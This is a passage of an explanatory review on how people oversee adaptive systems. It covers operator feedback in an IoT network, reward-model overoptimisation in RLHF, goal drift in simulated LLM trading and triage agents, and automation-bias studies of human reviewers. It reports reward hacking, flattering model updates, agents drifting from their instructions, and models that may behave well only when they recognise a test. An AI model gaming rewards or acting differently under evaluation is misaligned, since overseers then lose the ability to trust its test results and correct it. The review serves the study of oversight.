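The measure treats all ranks as evenly spaced, which is one weakness. Dropping from the first class to the second counts as much as dropping from the fourth to the fifth, although stakeholders might barely notice the former and find the latter intolerable. A reviewer should therefore also look at the actual packet loss.

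### The other scenarios

Gheibi and Weyns tested whether the result depended on the base scenario by using two preference orders (packet loss first or energy first) and six orders in which groups of classes appeared. They ran each combination with and without feedback, for a total of 24 scenarios.

Across all the simulation experiments, mean utility was 0.79 with feedback and 0.68 without. Mean ranking satisfaction, for which lower is better, was 0.07 with feedback and 0.18 without. One sentence in the paper swaps these two satisfaction values, but the order given here matches the results table and the paper's conclusion that feedback helps.

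The median utility was 0.81 both with and without operator feedback, so feedback made hardly any difference in a typical cycle. It helped by preventing periods of low utility. The middle half of the utility values lay between 0.80 and 0.82 with feedback, and between 0.64 and 0.83 without it.

The benefit also varied a great deal with the order in which the classes appeared. These are the mean utilities, averaged over both preference orders:

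| Order of appearance | Without feedback | With feedback | Ideal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The gain was statistically significant in orders 1, 2 and 5. Gheibi and Weyns suggest that the other three posed no real challenge, since every version did well. That is clearly true of order 6 but more doubtful for orders 3 and 4. The Mann-Whitney U test they used depends on how often a value from one group exceeds a value from the other, so a handful of disastrous cycles barely affects it. In orders 3 and 4 the medians were nearly equal, but utility varied almost three times as much without feedback. An operator who mainly wants to avoid disasters would have reason to give feedback there too. Feedback significantly improved results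 on the ranking measure in every order except the sixth.

The design's least favorable result was in order 2, where feedback closed slightly less than half of the gap between the layer without feedback and the ideal classifier.

Feedback also helped more when stakeholders put energy first, raising mean utility by 0.17, compared with 0.04 when they put packet loss first. The scoring may partly explain the difference, because the energy score falls from its maximum to zero within half a millicoulomb, so a small mistake lowers utility a lot when energy has the larger weight.

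In five of the six orders, the layer with feedback had a higher mean utility than the "ideal" classifier. This can happen because that classifier is ideal only at sorting configurations into classes. A class can contain configurations with quite different utility scores, and the system picks one of them at random.

### How close to ideal

Gheibi and Weyns conclude that the layer with feedback performs close to an ideal classifier. In the base scenario, they found no significant evidence that the ideal classifier had higher utility (*p* = 0.114). But a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real difference, so this result doesn't show that the two are equal. To support equality, they could have fixed in advance the largest gap that would not matter, say 0.02, and shown that the true gap was very likely smaller. The observed gap of 0.008 is reassuring. The gap of 0.064 in order 2 is less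 so, though it was also non-significant (*p* = 0.110).

The tests have another weakness. The Mann-Whitney test assumes independent results, and Gheibi and Weyns checked this by looking for correlation between the versions. Most of the *p*-values were close to zero, which they took to rule out dependence, but a low value normally means that the results are correlated. Consecutive cycles of one simulation also tend to resemble each other. These problems cast little doubt on a difference as large as 38% against 18% packet loss, but the exact *p*-values for the smaller differences deserve little weight.

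### The programmed operator

The experiment's biggest limitation is that no person took part. The simulator ranked the new classes itself, using the preference order that Gheibi and Weyns had set for the scenario, so its feedback was always correct. The experiment shows the value of correct feedback but does not test whether people would give it.

It also raises the question of why an operator is needed. If stakeholders can state their preference as a rule, such as "less packet loss first, then less energy", engineers can install that rule and let the software rank new classes by itself. The condition with feedback in effect did this. The simulations did not include a case that requires a human operator, where nobody has managed to write the preference down, for instance because stakeholders have never had to decide how much packet loss they would accept to save battery power.

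Mistakes would reduce the benefit, and a wrong ranking can be worse than none, since it sends the system looking for outcomes that people dislike. Suppose a correct ranking gives a utility of 0.80, no ranking gives 0.58, and a wrong one gives 0.40 (the last figure is invented). If the operator is right with probability *q*, feedback is worthwhile only if

0.80*q* + 0.40(1 − *q*) > 0.58

which requires *q* to be above 0.45. An operator who was right 70% of the time would bring utility to 0.68, less than half of the gain in the experiment.

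Slow answers would also reduce the gain. If the new classes appeared in the evening and the operator ranked them eight hours later, 48 of the roughly 100 remaining cycles would run on the old ranking. Mean utility over the remaining cycles would then be about 0.69, so about half of the gain would again be lost.

Unlike programs, people also react to being asked for feedback. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports experiments in which giving feedback on questions with an objectively correct answer lowered participants' trust in a system and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the system improved. Feedback on matters of opinion had no such effect. If these results carry over to self-adaptive systems, the chemist at the gas station might lose trust in a classifier even as it improved, while an operator who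 ranks classes by preference would be less affected.

The simulated stakeholders also kept one preference order throughout each scenario, so only the outcomes drifted. Gheibi and Weyns leave changing goals to future work. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021), a review of 109 studies, had already listed more complex types of goals among the main open challenges.

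All 24 scenarios came from one simulated network and one type of classifier, as Gheibi and Weyns acknowledge. A useful next experiment would be to give real operators the same screens, brief them on what the stakeholders want, and change the brief halfway through. That would test whether operators rank the classes correctly and whether they update the ranking when only the stakeholders' wishes have changed.

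### Repair without a person

When the goal is settled and a trustworthy simulator exists, software can do the checking and retraining itself. *Verify, Augment, Improve* (Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues, 2026) introduces VAI, a framework that works this way, and tests it on a simulated hospital robot that escorts patients, follows a doctor to a storage room and carries equipment.

The robot's mission should succeed with a probability above 0.9. If a fast learned model predicts less than that, the managing system looks for better settings, such as a different robot speed or a different distance between robot and human. The fast model is necessary because the robot can't wait for a full simulation of every option, but it is unreliable in situations that were rare in its training data. After each adaptation, VAI therefore does the following in the background:

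1. It checks the chosen settings against a slower, trusted model, which Benecchi and colleagues call the ground truth. If the fast model predicted success above 0.9 and the trusted model disagrees, the adaptation counts as a failure.
2. It explains the failure by fitting a simple linear model to the fast model's predictions around that point. This shows which features, such as the robot's speed or battery charge, influenced the prediction most.
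3. It generates 50 new situations close to the failure, varying the influential features more widely than the others.
4. It labels the new situations with the trusted model, adds them to the training data, retrains the fast model and puts it into service.

Benecchi and colleagues report two test subjects, but both are versions of the same hospital scenario. In each, the fast model learned from 500 examples. The first used another learned model, trained on 1,000 examples, as its ground truth. The second used a statistical model checker, which estimates the probability of success by running many simulations. The second test is more convincing because the first only checks one learned model against another trained on more examples.

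For each subject, they ran 100 adaptation requests from situations that did not meet the requirement. They repaired the fast model after failures, then ran the same 100 requests again. The success rate rose by an average of 6.89 percentage points in the first subject and 10.88 in the second, across three ways of generating the new situations. The three values listed for the second subject average 10.55, not 10.88, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

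The repairs produced a modest improvement. The description of the set-up suggests that 50 of the 100 requests failed at first, in which case about 40 would still have failed afterwards. Rerunning the same requests is also an easier test than running new ones, and may overstate the benefit, because the new training data came from the neighbourhood of those failures.

The explanations contributed little to the gain. In the second subject, the success rate rose by 11.33 points with explanations and by 10.0 when VAI picked random situations near the failure. Most of the benefit seems to come from extra, correctly labelled data. Benecchi and colleagues did not compare this with the same amount of new data from elsewhere, so it is unclear how much sampling near the failure helps.

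Speed is not a major obstacle. Generating the situations took about a second at most, and the model checker took 16 seconds on average for each one. Labelling all 50 in sequence would therefore take about 14 minutes, during which the robot can keep working.

VAI thus automates much of the model fidelity check, but it has two gaps. It examines only the settings the system chose, so it misses good ones that the fast model wrongly rejected. It also assumes the ground truth is accurate. Benecchi and colleagues suggest updating the simulator to match observations from the real system, but somebody would still have to confirm that this works.

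VAI cannot validate the goal, because the requirement stays the same throughout. A mission counts as successful when the robot completes all its services. Suppose the robot hurries unsteady patients along the corridor, so that they reach the analysis room on time but frightened. Every such mission would count as a success, in the trusted simulator as well. VAI would have nothing to repair until someone on the ward asked the patients and added their comfort to the goal.

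## Experiments on language models: outdated reward models and drifting agents

The hospital robot's requirement was a probability that software could check. Software has no comparable way to check much of what people want from a language model, such as a helpful answer or a fair summary. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a learned model whose output serves as the goal, so when it becomes inaccurate, the language model is trained toward the wrong goal.

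Many language-model agents receive their goals as written instructions. Their weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed while they work, but their behaviour can still drift from the instructions. Researchers have measured both this drift and the failures of outdated reward models, mostly in experiments where software simulated people.

### Learning from comparisons

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two answers to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. The reward model reads the prompt and an answer and produces a score, *R*. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts the scores of answers A and B into the probability that people prefer A:

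P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(*R*(B) − *R*(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts a probability of about 0.73 that the person prefers A. If the person picked B, training adjusts the reward model to make that choice more probable. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the language model's starting behaviour.

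People only judged answers from the starting model. As training continues, the language model writes different answers, and the reward model has to score kinds of text that nobody compared. If people preferred the more detailed of two short answers, the reward model may learn that longer is better and keep raising its scores even when answers become too long for readers. This change in the text being scored is covariate drift. Here the training itself causes it, even if nobody's wishes have changed.

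Collecting more comparisons of the old answers may not be enough. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why, when a reward model can't represent human judgement perfectly, the best fit for the first answers is generally not the best fit for later ones, even with unlimited data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) adds that the starting model's answers mostly earn low rewards. The reward model therefore gets little training in distinguishing good answers from excellent ones, which it has to do later in the language model's training.

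### Overoptimisation

According to the theorems on incomplete proxies, true utility can fall while the proxy keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because human judgements are expensive. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

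They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the starting model's, the gold scores fitted these curves:

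- best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-*n*, the curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the benefit is gone at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when the proxy picks from about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 when it picks from 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, which makes the good fit more convincing.

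Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

A developer who watched only the proxy score would see steady improvement throughout and would need fresh judgements of the current answers to notice the fall.

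The gold model stayed fixed, so the experiment isolates the effect of optimisation and can't show what happens when people's wishes change too. Human judges also disagree with each other and make mistakes. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of preference data to the scaling law. Its formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in its experiments, and could help developers estimate how much optimisation a given set of comparisons will support. But it has the same limitation, because its labels came from a model with 70 billion parameters rather than from people.

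### Refreshing the comparisons

The obvious remedy is to ask people to judge the new answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated their reward models and language models about once a week with fresh human feedback, which in effect gave the reward models a weekly review. They reported that this improved their data and models efficiently.

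In each round, as *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes, developers train the reward model on human comparisons of answers, train the language model to maximise the reward model's scores, and collect new pairs of answers from the updated language model for people to compare. Developers of the Claude and Llama models have used versions of this procedure.

Wolf and colleagues tested whether the repetition eliminates overoptimisation or only delays it. They ran four rounds with small models, each adding comparisons for 1,000 instructions, and again used a larger reward model as the judge. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. When the language model moved very far from its starting behaviour, the gold score became negative in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. The gains levelled off after about three rounds,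 and some overoptimisation remained.

They found that training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the language model from its original version in every round was also the safest option. When they continued from the latest version instead, the model could not recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A reviewer who finds a badly trained reward model may therefore have to replace its scores and also restore an earlier language model.

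Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested how often to refresh. Their team at Google DeepMind compared four methods on a language model with 9 billion parameters:

| Method | New comparisons before each update of the language model |
|---|---|
| Offline | The full set, all collected from the starting model |
| Periodic | 25,600, followed by training from scratch on all comparisons so far |
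| Online | 64, followed by a small adjustment |
| Online with selected pairs | 64, choosing pairs on which the reward model is most uncertain |

The last method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the offline method's results with 200,000. If each comparison took a person one minute, that would reduce the work from about 3,300 hours to about 330. The choice of pairs also matters, and the method avoids uninformative ones such as "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

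Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at one million comparisons by extending a curve well beyond their 200,000 training prompts. A reward model trained on human feedback supplied all the choices and judged the final answers, so the result shows efficient learning of that model's preferences. A trial with people might show a smaller saving.

Frequent updates also caused a problem in earlier online methods, where performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every training signal. Even when the reward model is refreshed often, the effects of the updates still need to be checked.

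### Updating without people, and changing wishes

Since 2022, researchers have moved from roughly weekly updates towards continuous ones and learned more about which data to keep. Some now try to reduce the need for fresh human judgements. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) presents SAVE, which updates the reward model using the language model's current answers and the reward model's own scores. This could keep the reward model up to date with new kinds of answer between human reviews.

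But it can't show what people think of those answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites experiments in which purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge, and concludes that human preference data is still necessary. It also describes a method called APO that doesn't need new human labels at every step. The main risk the survey identifies is that the two models may adapt to each other in ways that make the exploitation harder to see without removing it. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update, which suggests that badly chosen rewards are also a problem outside the laboratory.

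All these experiments on refreshing reward models kept the judge's preferences fixed, so the advice to retain old comparisons may be less reliable when preferences change. If people's wishes changed before the last of four equal rounds, three quarters of the combined data would reflect the old wishes, and retraining could preserve them much as reward lock-in does.

Reviewers could test for this by asking people to judge some old pairs again. If 30 of 200 choices changed over a year, that might reflect new wishes or ordinary inconsistency. Asking a similar group twice within a week would give a baseline for inconsistency. If only 8 of 200 choices changed within the week, reviewers would have good reason to drop some old comparisons or give them less weight.

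### Goal drift in simulated trading

Fixing a language model's weights removes the problem of repeated training, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its context, the text it receives at each step. The context usually includes the original instructions and a growing record of messages and actions. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep to their instructions as this record grows.

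Each agent managed a portfolio for an invented firm, Apex Capital. Its system prompt, the operator's initial instructions, gave it the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, which represented three months, it received new prices and could buy or sell shares. Since the two goals favoured different shares, a program could measure drift from the trades without relying on the agent's explanations.

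In one test, agents received news and e-mails that argued for the other goal. An agent that was minimising emissions might get a complaint from a pension trustee about poor returns. None of the messages directly told the agent to change its goal. In another test, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a target, then return to reducing emissions. Arike and colleagues could then see whether the agent kept pursuing profit after the fund reached the target.

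They measured drift in two ways:

- Drift through action is the drop in the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.
- Drift through inaction is the excess share of the final portfolio that the agent still holds in the wrong companies after it should have sold them. If it holds 30% instead of 5%, the score is 0.25.

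Both scores run from 0 to 1, and improvements over the baseline count as 0. A score of 0.93 describes a shift in how the money was used, not the share of agents or decisions that drifted.

The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Under pressure, and with a prompt that only stated the goal, drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. A more forceful prompt to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

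That prompt was less effective when agents had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, and drifted only slightly through inaction after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process).

Drift through inaction was generally larger. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, put new money into the right shares but increasingly failed to sell the old ones. A reviewer who checked only its purchases would conclude that it was following its goal. Reviews should therefore also cover what an agent failed to do, such as positions it kept or alerts it never sent.

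### Why the agents drifted

To test whether the distance between the instructions and the latest decision caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a meaningless message of the same length. Drift was much lower in almost every case. They then filled the record with examples of the agent replying in random strings. Drift rose with the number of examples, which suggests that agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour.

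A third test swapped records between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less after reading Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record than after reading its own, while Sonnet drifted more after reading GPT-4o mini's. Copying past behavior is a plausible explanation for the drift, but it is not established, because many of the differences were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, an agent that has made the same mistake many times is more likely to make it again, and an early review would help more than a late one.

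The experiment used one artificial environment with two sharply opposed goals. Arike and colleagues warn that this environment is too easy for comparing more capable models. They studied only goals given in prompts, so their results don't show whether goals acquired in training drift similarly.

### Inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models. Over 30 steps under pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal of maximising profits, but all seven newer models showed essentially no drift.

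Next, after GPT-4o mini had drifted, they had each newer model take over for 10 steps with the full record in its context. In a separate test, the operator reversed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. In a third, a user message contradicted the system prompt. "Reasoning" in the table means the model writes out its reasoning before acting.

| Model | After taking over the drifted run | When the operator reversed the goal | When a user contradicted the system prompt |
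|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Kept to the original goal | Switched | Always followed the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continued the drift | Switched | Usually followed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Recognised the goal but struggled to pursue it | Switched | Usually followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Usually kept the old goal | Usually followed the user |
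| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Recognised the goal but struggled to pursue it | Usually switched | Followed the system prompt more often than without reasoning |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Usually kept the old goal | Second only to the GPT-5 models |

How well a model followed the system prompt in a direct conflict thus poorly predicted how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B followed the prompt well but was bad at resisting drift. In a harder version of the takeover, after a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within 10 steps. Most of the other models invested new money correctly but failed to sell their old shares, the same pattern of inaction that Arike and colleagues found.

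The goal reversal matters most for reviews. After reviewers correct an agent's instructions, the agent can still act on the old ones because its record is full of them. It would be sensible to restart the agent with a clean context after a correction and check its first few decisions. Asking it to state its goal is not enough. In the earlier experiment, agents' statements matched their drift scores fairly well, but several of the newer models identified the right goal and still failed to carry it out.

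Menon and colleagues ran each trading test only 10 times, and results varied considerably between runs. They also scored drift differently from Arike and colleagues, so the two papers' scores aren't directly comparable. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the right shares and leaves the rest unspent, Menon and colleagues' formula gives 0.1, whereas the earlier formula could give 0.2.

### When drift is an improvement

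Menon and colleagues also tested agents that ordered the queue in a simulated emergency room. The system prompt told them to put insured patients first, while messages and reported deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini, though Qwen3-235B did not recover fully in either takeover test. These results suggest that inherited drift depends heavily on the task, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to tell why.

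The drift score in this test measures obedience to the prompt. An agent scores a perfect 0 by leaving a critically ill patient to wait behind an insured patient with a minor injury. Many people would think an agent that "drifted" had done the right thing. A high score means that the agent's behaviour no longer matches its instructions, and a reviewer then needs goal validation to decide which of the two to change.

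### Projections of agent drift

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures, including how consistently agents use their tools and how often people have to intervene. It reports modelled results in which task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% in drifting systems and drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions.

These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, in which Rath modelled the typical behaviour of several language models. They follow from the simulation's assumptions and don't measure how often running agents drift. The index may still be a useful list of things to monitor. But it treats an agent's first 20 interactions as the standard, so an agent that started badly and improved could appear unstable.

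### Agents that change themselves

Some agents can make lasting changes to how they work. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for robots that continue to learn after deployment. It divides what can change into five parts: the policy that selects actions, perception, memory, the workflow for planning tasks, and the software's model of the robot's body. The procedure that makes these changes can also change.

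The survey's framework separates two loops. In the fast loop, the robot acts within milliseconds or seconds while its five parts stay fixed. In the slow loop, it uses hours or months of experience to propose an update, which must pass a safety check before the robot adopts it. A world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, performs this check within limits that people set. The framework is conceptual, and the survey notes that the field lacks a standard benchmark for robots that keep changing.

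Experiments on simpler systems give some indirect evidence about such changes. The takeover test resembles an agent reading a flawed memory, and several capable models repeated the flaw. Wolf and colleagues' repeated training resembles successive changes to an agent's weights, and continuing from a damaged version made recovery difficult. But no agent decided what to change in either experiment, and neither experiment measured whether the system became more willing to do dangerous things. These results are a reason to check each update, though they don't show how often self-modification makes an agent unsafe.

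The slow loop is the natural place for a human check because the robot can keep working in its present form while someone examines the proposal. A possible division of the work, which is a synthesis rather than a tested design, is:

| Proposed change | What a person could check first | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A sample of new entries, especially records of actions that broke the goal | Delete the entries |
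| Tools or workflow | The code, its permissions and a trial run in isolation | Restore the old version |
| Weights | The old and new models' answers to the same cases | Restore the saved weights |
| The update procedure | Every change, because it affects all later updates | Restore the old procedure |

People could not read every entry in a busy agent's memory, so software would have to handle most routine changes. Nguyen and colleagues find that world models are already replacing people in checking updates, and that developers increasingly put changes in small modules instead of the main weights, which makes mistakes easier to undo.

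A reviewer should compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous version, because small losses can add up. Suppose an agent passes 98% of its safety tests, and the rules let each update lower the figure by one percentage point. Twenty acceptable updates could bring it down to 78%. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that existing systems don't explicitly prevent updates from eroding safety-critical abilities. They propose measuring the rate of such losses over a robot's whole working life.

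### When a model recognises a test

All these checks assume that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. DeltaIoT's classifier gives the same output for the same numbers wherever they come from, but a language model can detect signs that a situation is artificial. Menon and colleagues found explicit remarks to this effect in some of their transcripts. They also cite a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, which reported that language models often detect when they are being evaluated.

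A model that recognises when it is being tested could look better than it is. Suppose an agent breaks its instructions in 5% of real cases, but recognises 80% of test cases as tests and follows its instructions in all of those. It would then fail only 1% of the tests. With 100 test cases, the chance of seeing at least one failure would fall from over 99% to about 63%, and a reviewer who saw one failure would still greatly underestimate how often the agent breaks its instructions in real use.

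The experiment could also exaggerate, rather than understate, how readily models abandon their instructions in real work. Menon and colleagues suggest that some models may have followed the user over the system prompt because they took the conflict for a test of flexibility. This is only a hypothesis, since they did not compare runs in which the models recognised the test with runs in which they did not.

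Periodic tests remain useful, and a failure shows that the agent can behave badly in at least some conditions. A pass is weaker evidence because the agent may behave well only in situations that look like tests. Decisions sampled from ordinary operation are better evidence of normal behaviour because nobody staged them. Reviewers can also build test cases from real records, vary them between reviews and keep them out of the agent's memory and training data. If the agent performs clearly better on these cases than on similar ones from its ordinary work, it may be recognising the tests.

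Sampling an agent's real decisions helps less with rare emergencies, because they may not have happened yet. Reviewers have to stage these emergencies, and the more dramatic the scenario, the more it may look like a test. When a mistake would be irreversible, limiting what the agent can do is safer than relying on a passed test.

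## Studies of how well people perform as reviewers

Sampled decisions, staged emergencies and new rankings only help if reviewers notice what is wrong and can act on it. Gheibi and Weyns's simulated operator always ranked new outcomes correctly, and the formula for review intervals takes the probability of detection as given. Studies of real people give some idea of how often reviewers miss problems. Most of these studies concern doctors, recruiters and other professionals who receive advice from a machine, so the results may not fully apply to someone who reviews a system's goals every three months.

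### Four conditions for effective oversight

In summer 2025, researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German seminar centre, to discuss how people can oversee AI systems. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, an account of the seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, defines oversight as monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risks. It lists four conditions for effective oversight: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues had already explained these conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024).

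Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and an action that would reduce it. The knowledge needn't be perfect, but it may have to be social or cultural as well as technical. A DeltaIoT reviewer needs to know what the goals are, what the network did and what the guards need from it. An excellent network engineer could understand the goals and the network's behaviour without knowing that a motion sensor now protects a door.

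Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer by default. A reviewer whose recommendations nobody reads has only a pseudo-option, even if engineers could install a new goal within a day.

Self-control means being able to choose an action and follow through, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Periodic review has an advantage here because it replaces constant watching with a few hours of concentrated work. But five hours of comparing radio configurations is also dull, so it would be sensible to spread the work over several days.

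A reviewer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. A reviewer who designed the current goals, or whose bonus depends on battery savings, may prefer to find nothing wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making the work more motivating and satisfying could encourage better intentions, but notes that designers may be unable to prevent conflicts of interest.

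The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues present them as one reasonable account among several. On their account, strength in one condition can't make up for the absence of another. If each condition held in 80% of reviews, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41%.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them. A reviewer makes an error of commission by approving a poor configuration because the software put it in the top class, and an error of omission by never asking about alarms because no chart shows them.

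An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, measured errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated them on a standard scale, with a suggested rating beside each image. They believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated the following shares of mammograms correctly:

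| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced these very large effects but did not remove them. But the comparison is between right and wrong advice, so part of each gap may reflect how much the right advice helped. The suggestions were also wrong unusually often for a product a hospital would buy.

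Another simulated study, of 223 healthcare professionals, did include a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

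The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The effect of extra work is worrying for goal reviews, because keeping a goal may take one signature, whereas changing it may take weeks of a designer's time.

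Some evidence also suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. Three of these nine tested experts on realistic work from their own field and found much weaker bias. All four studies without bias also tested experts on suitable tasks. People who care about the answer probably check more carefully, but the mammogram experiment shows that experts can still make serious mistakes on familiar work.

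A clinical trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, supports the same conclusion. A program did little better than chance at distinguishing notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This is decent evidence that the physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot. It doesn't show how often they would have caught a mistake, because the test compared the notes with each other and not with the right answers.

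### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied people who were free to overrule an AI system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair for a job or a loan.

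The applicants were real people. Earlier, 528 participants had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay money lent to them. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. There were three groups:

- 460 professionals chose without AI.
- 474 had advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 had advice from a "generic" system that used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

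Both AI systems graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. The professionals knew which kind of system they had and knew that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the AI's advice surprisingly little. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system, but the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

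The professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one, so the warning about discrimination made no difference. Without AI, they favoured women over otherwise similar men. They showed no such preference with the fair system, and favoured men with the generic one. The fair system did not reduce bias over nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This seems slightly too simple, because a reviewer could show both at once. The professionals rejected so much good advice that they gained nothing from it, yet bad advice influenced them enough to reverse the direction of their gender bias.

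When asked beforehand, the professionals were almost evenly split, with 51% preferring male applicants, but their choices without AI favoured women. People validating goals should therefore look at what stakeholders choose as well as ask what they want.

In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals said their role was to represent their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. It is therefore doubtful that they met two of the four conditions, those on intentions and knowledge. The payment scheme may have added to the problem with their intentions, because it rewarded them for picking strong performers and paid nothing for fairness.

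### From single decisions to periodic review

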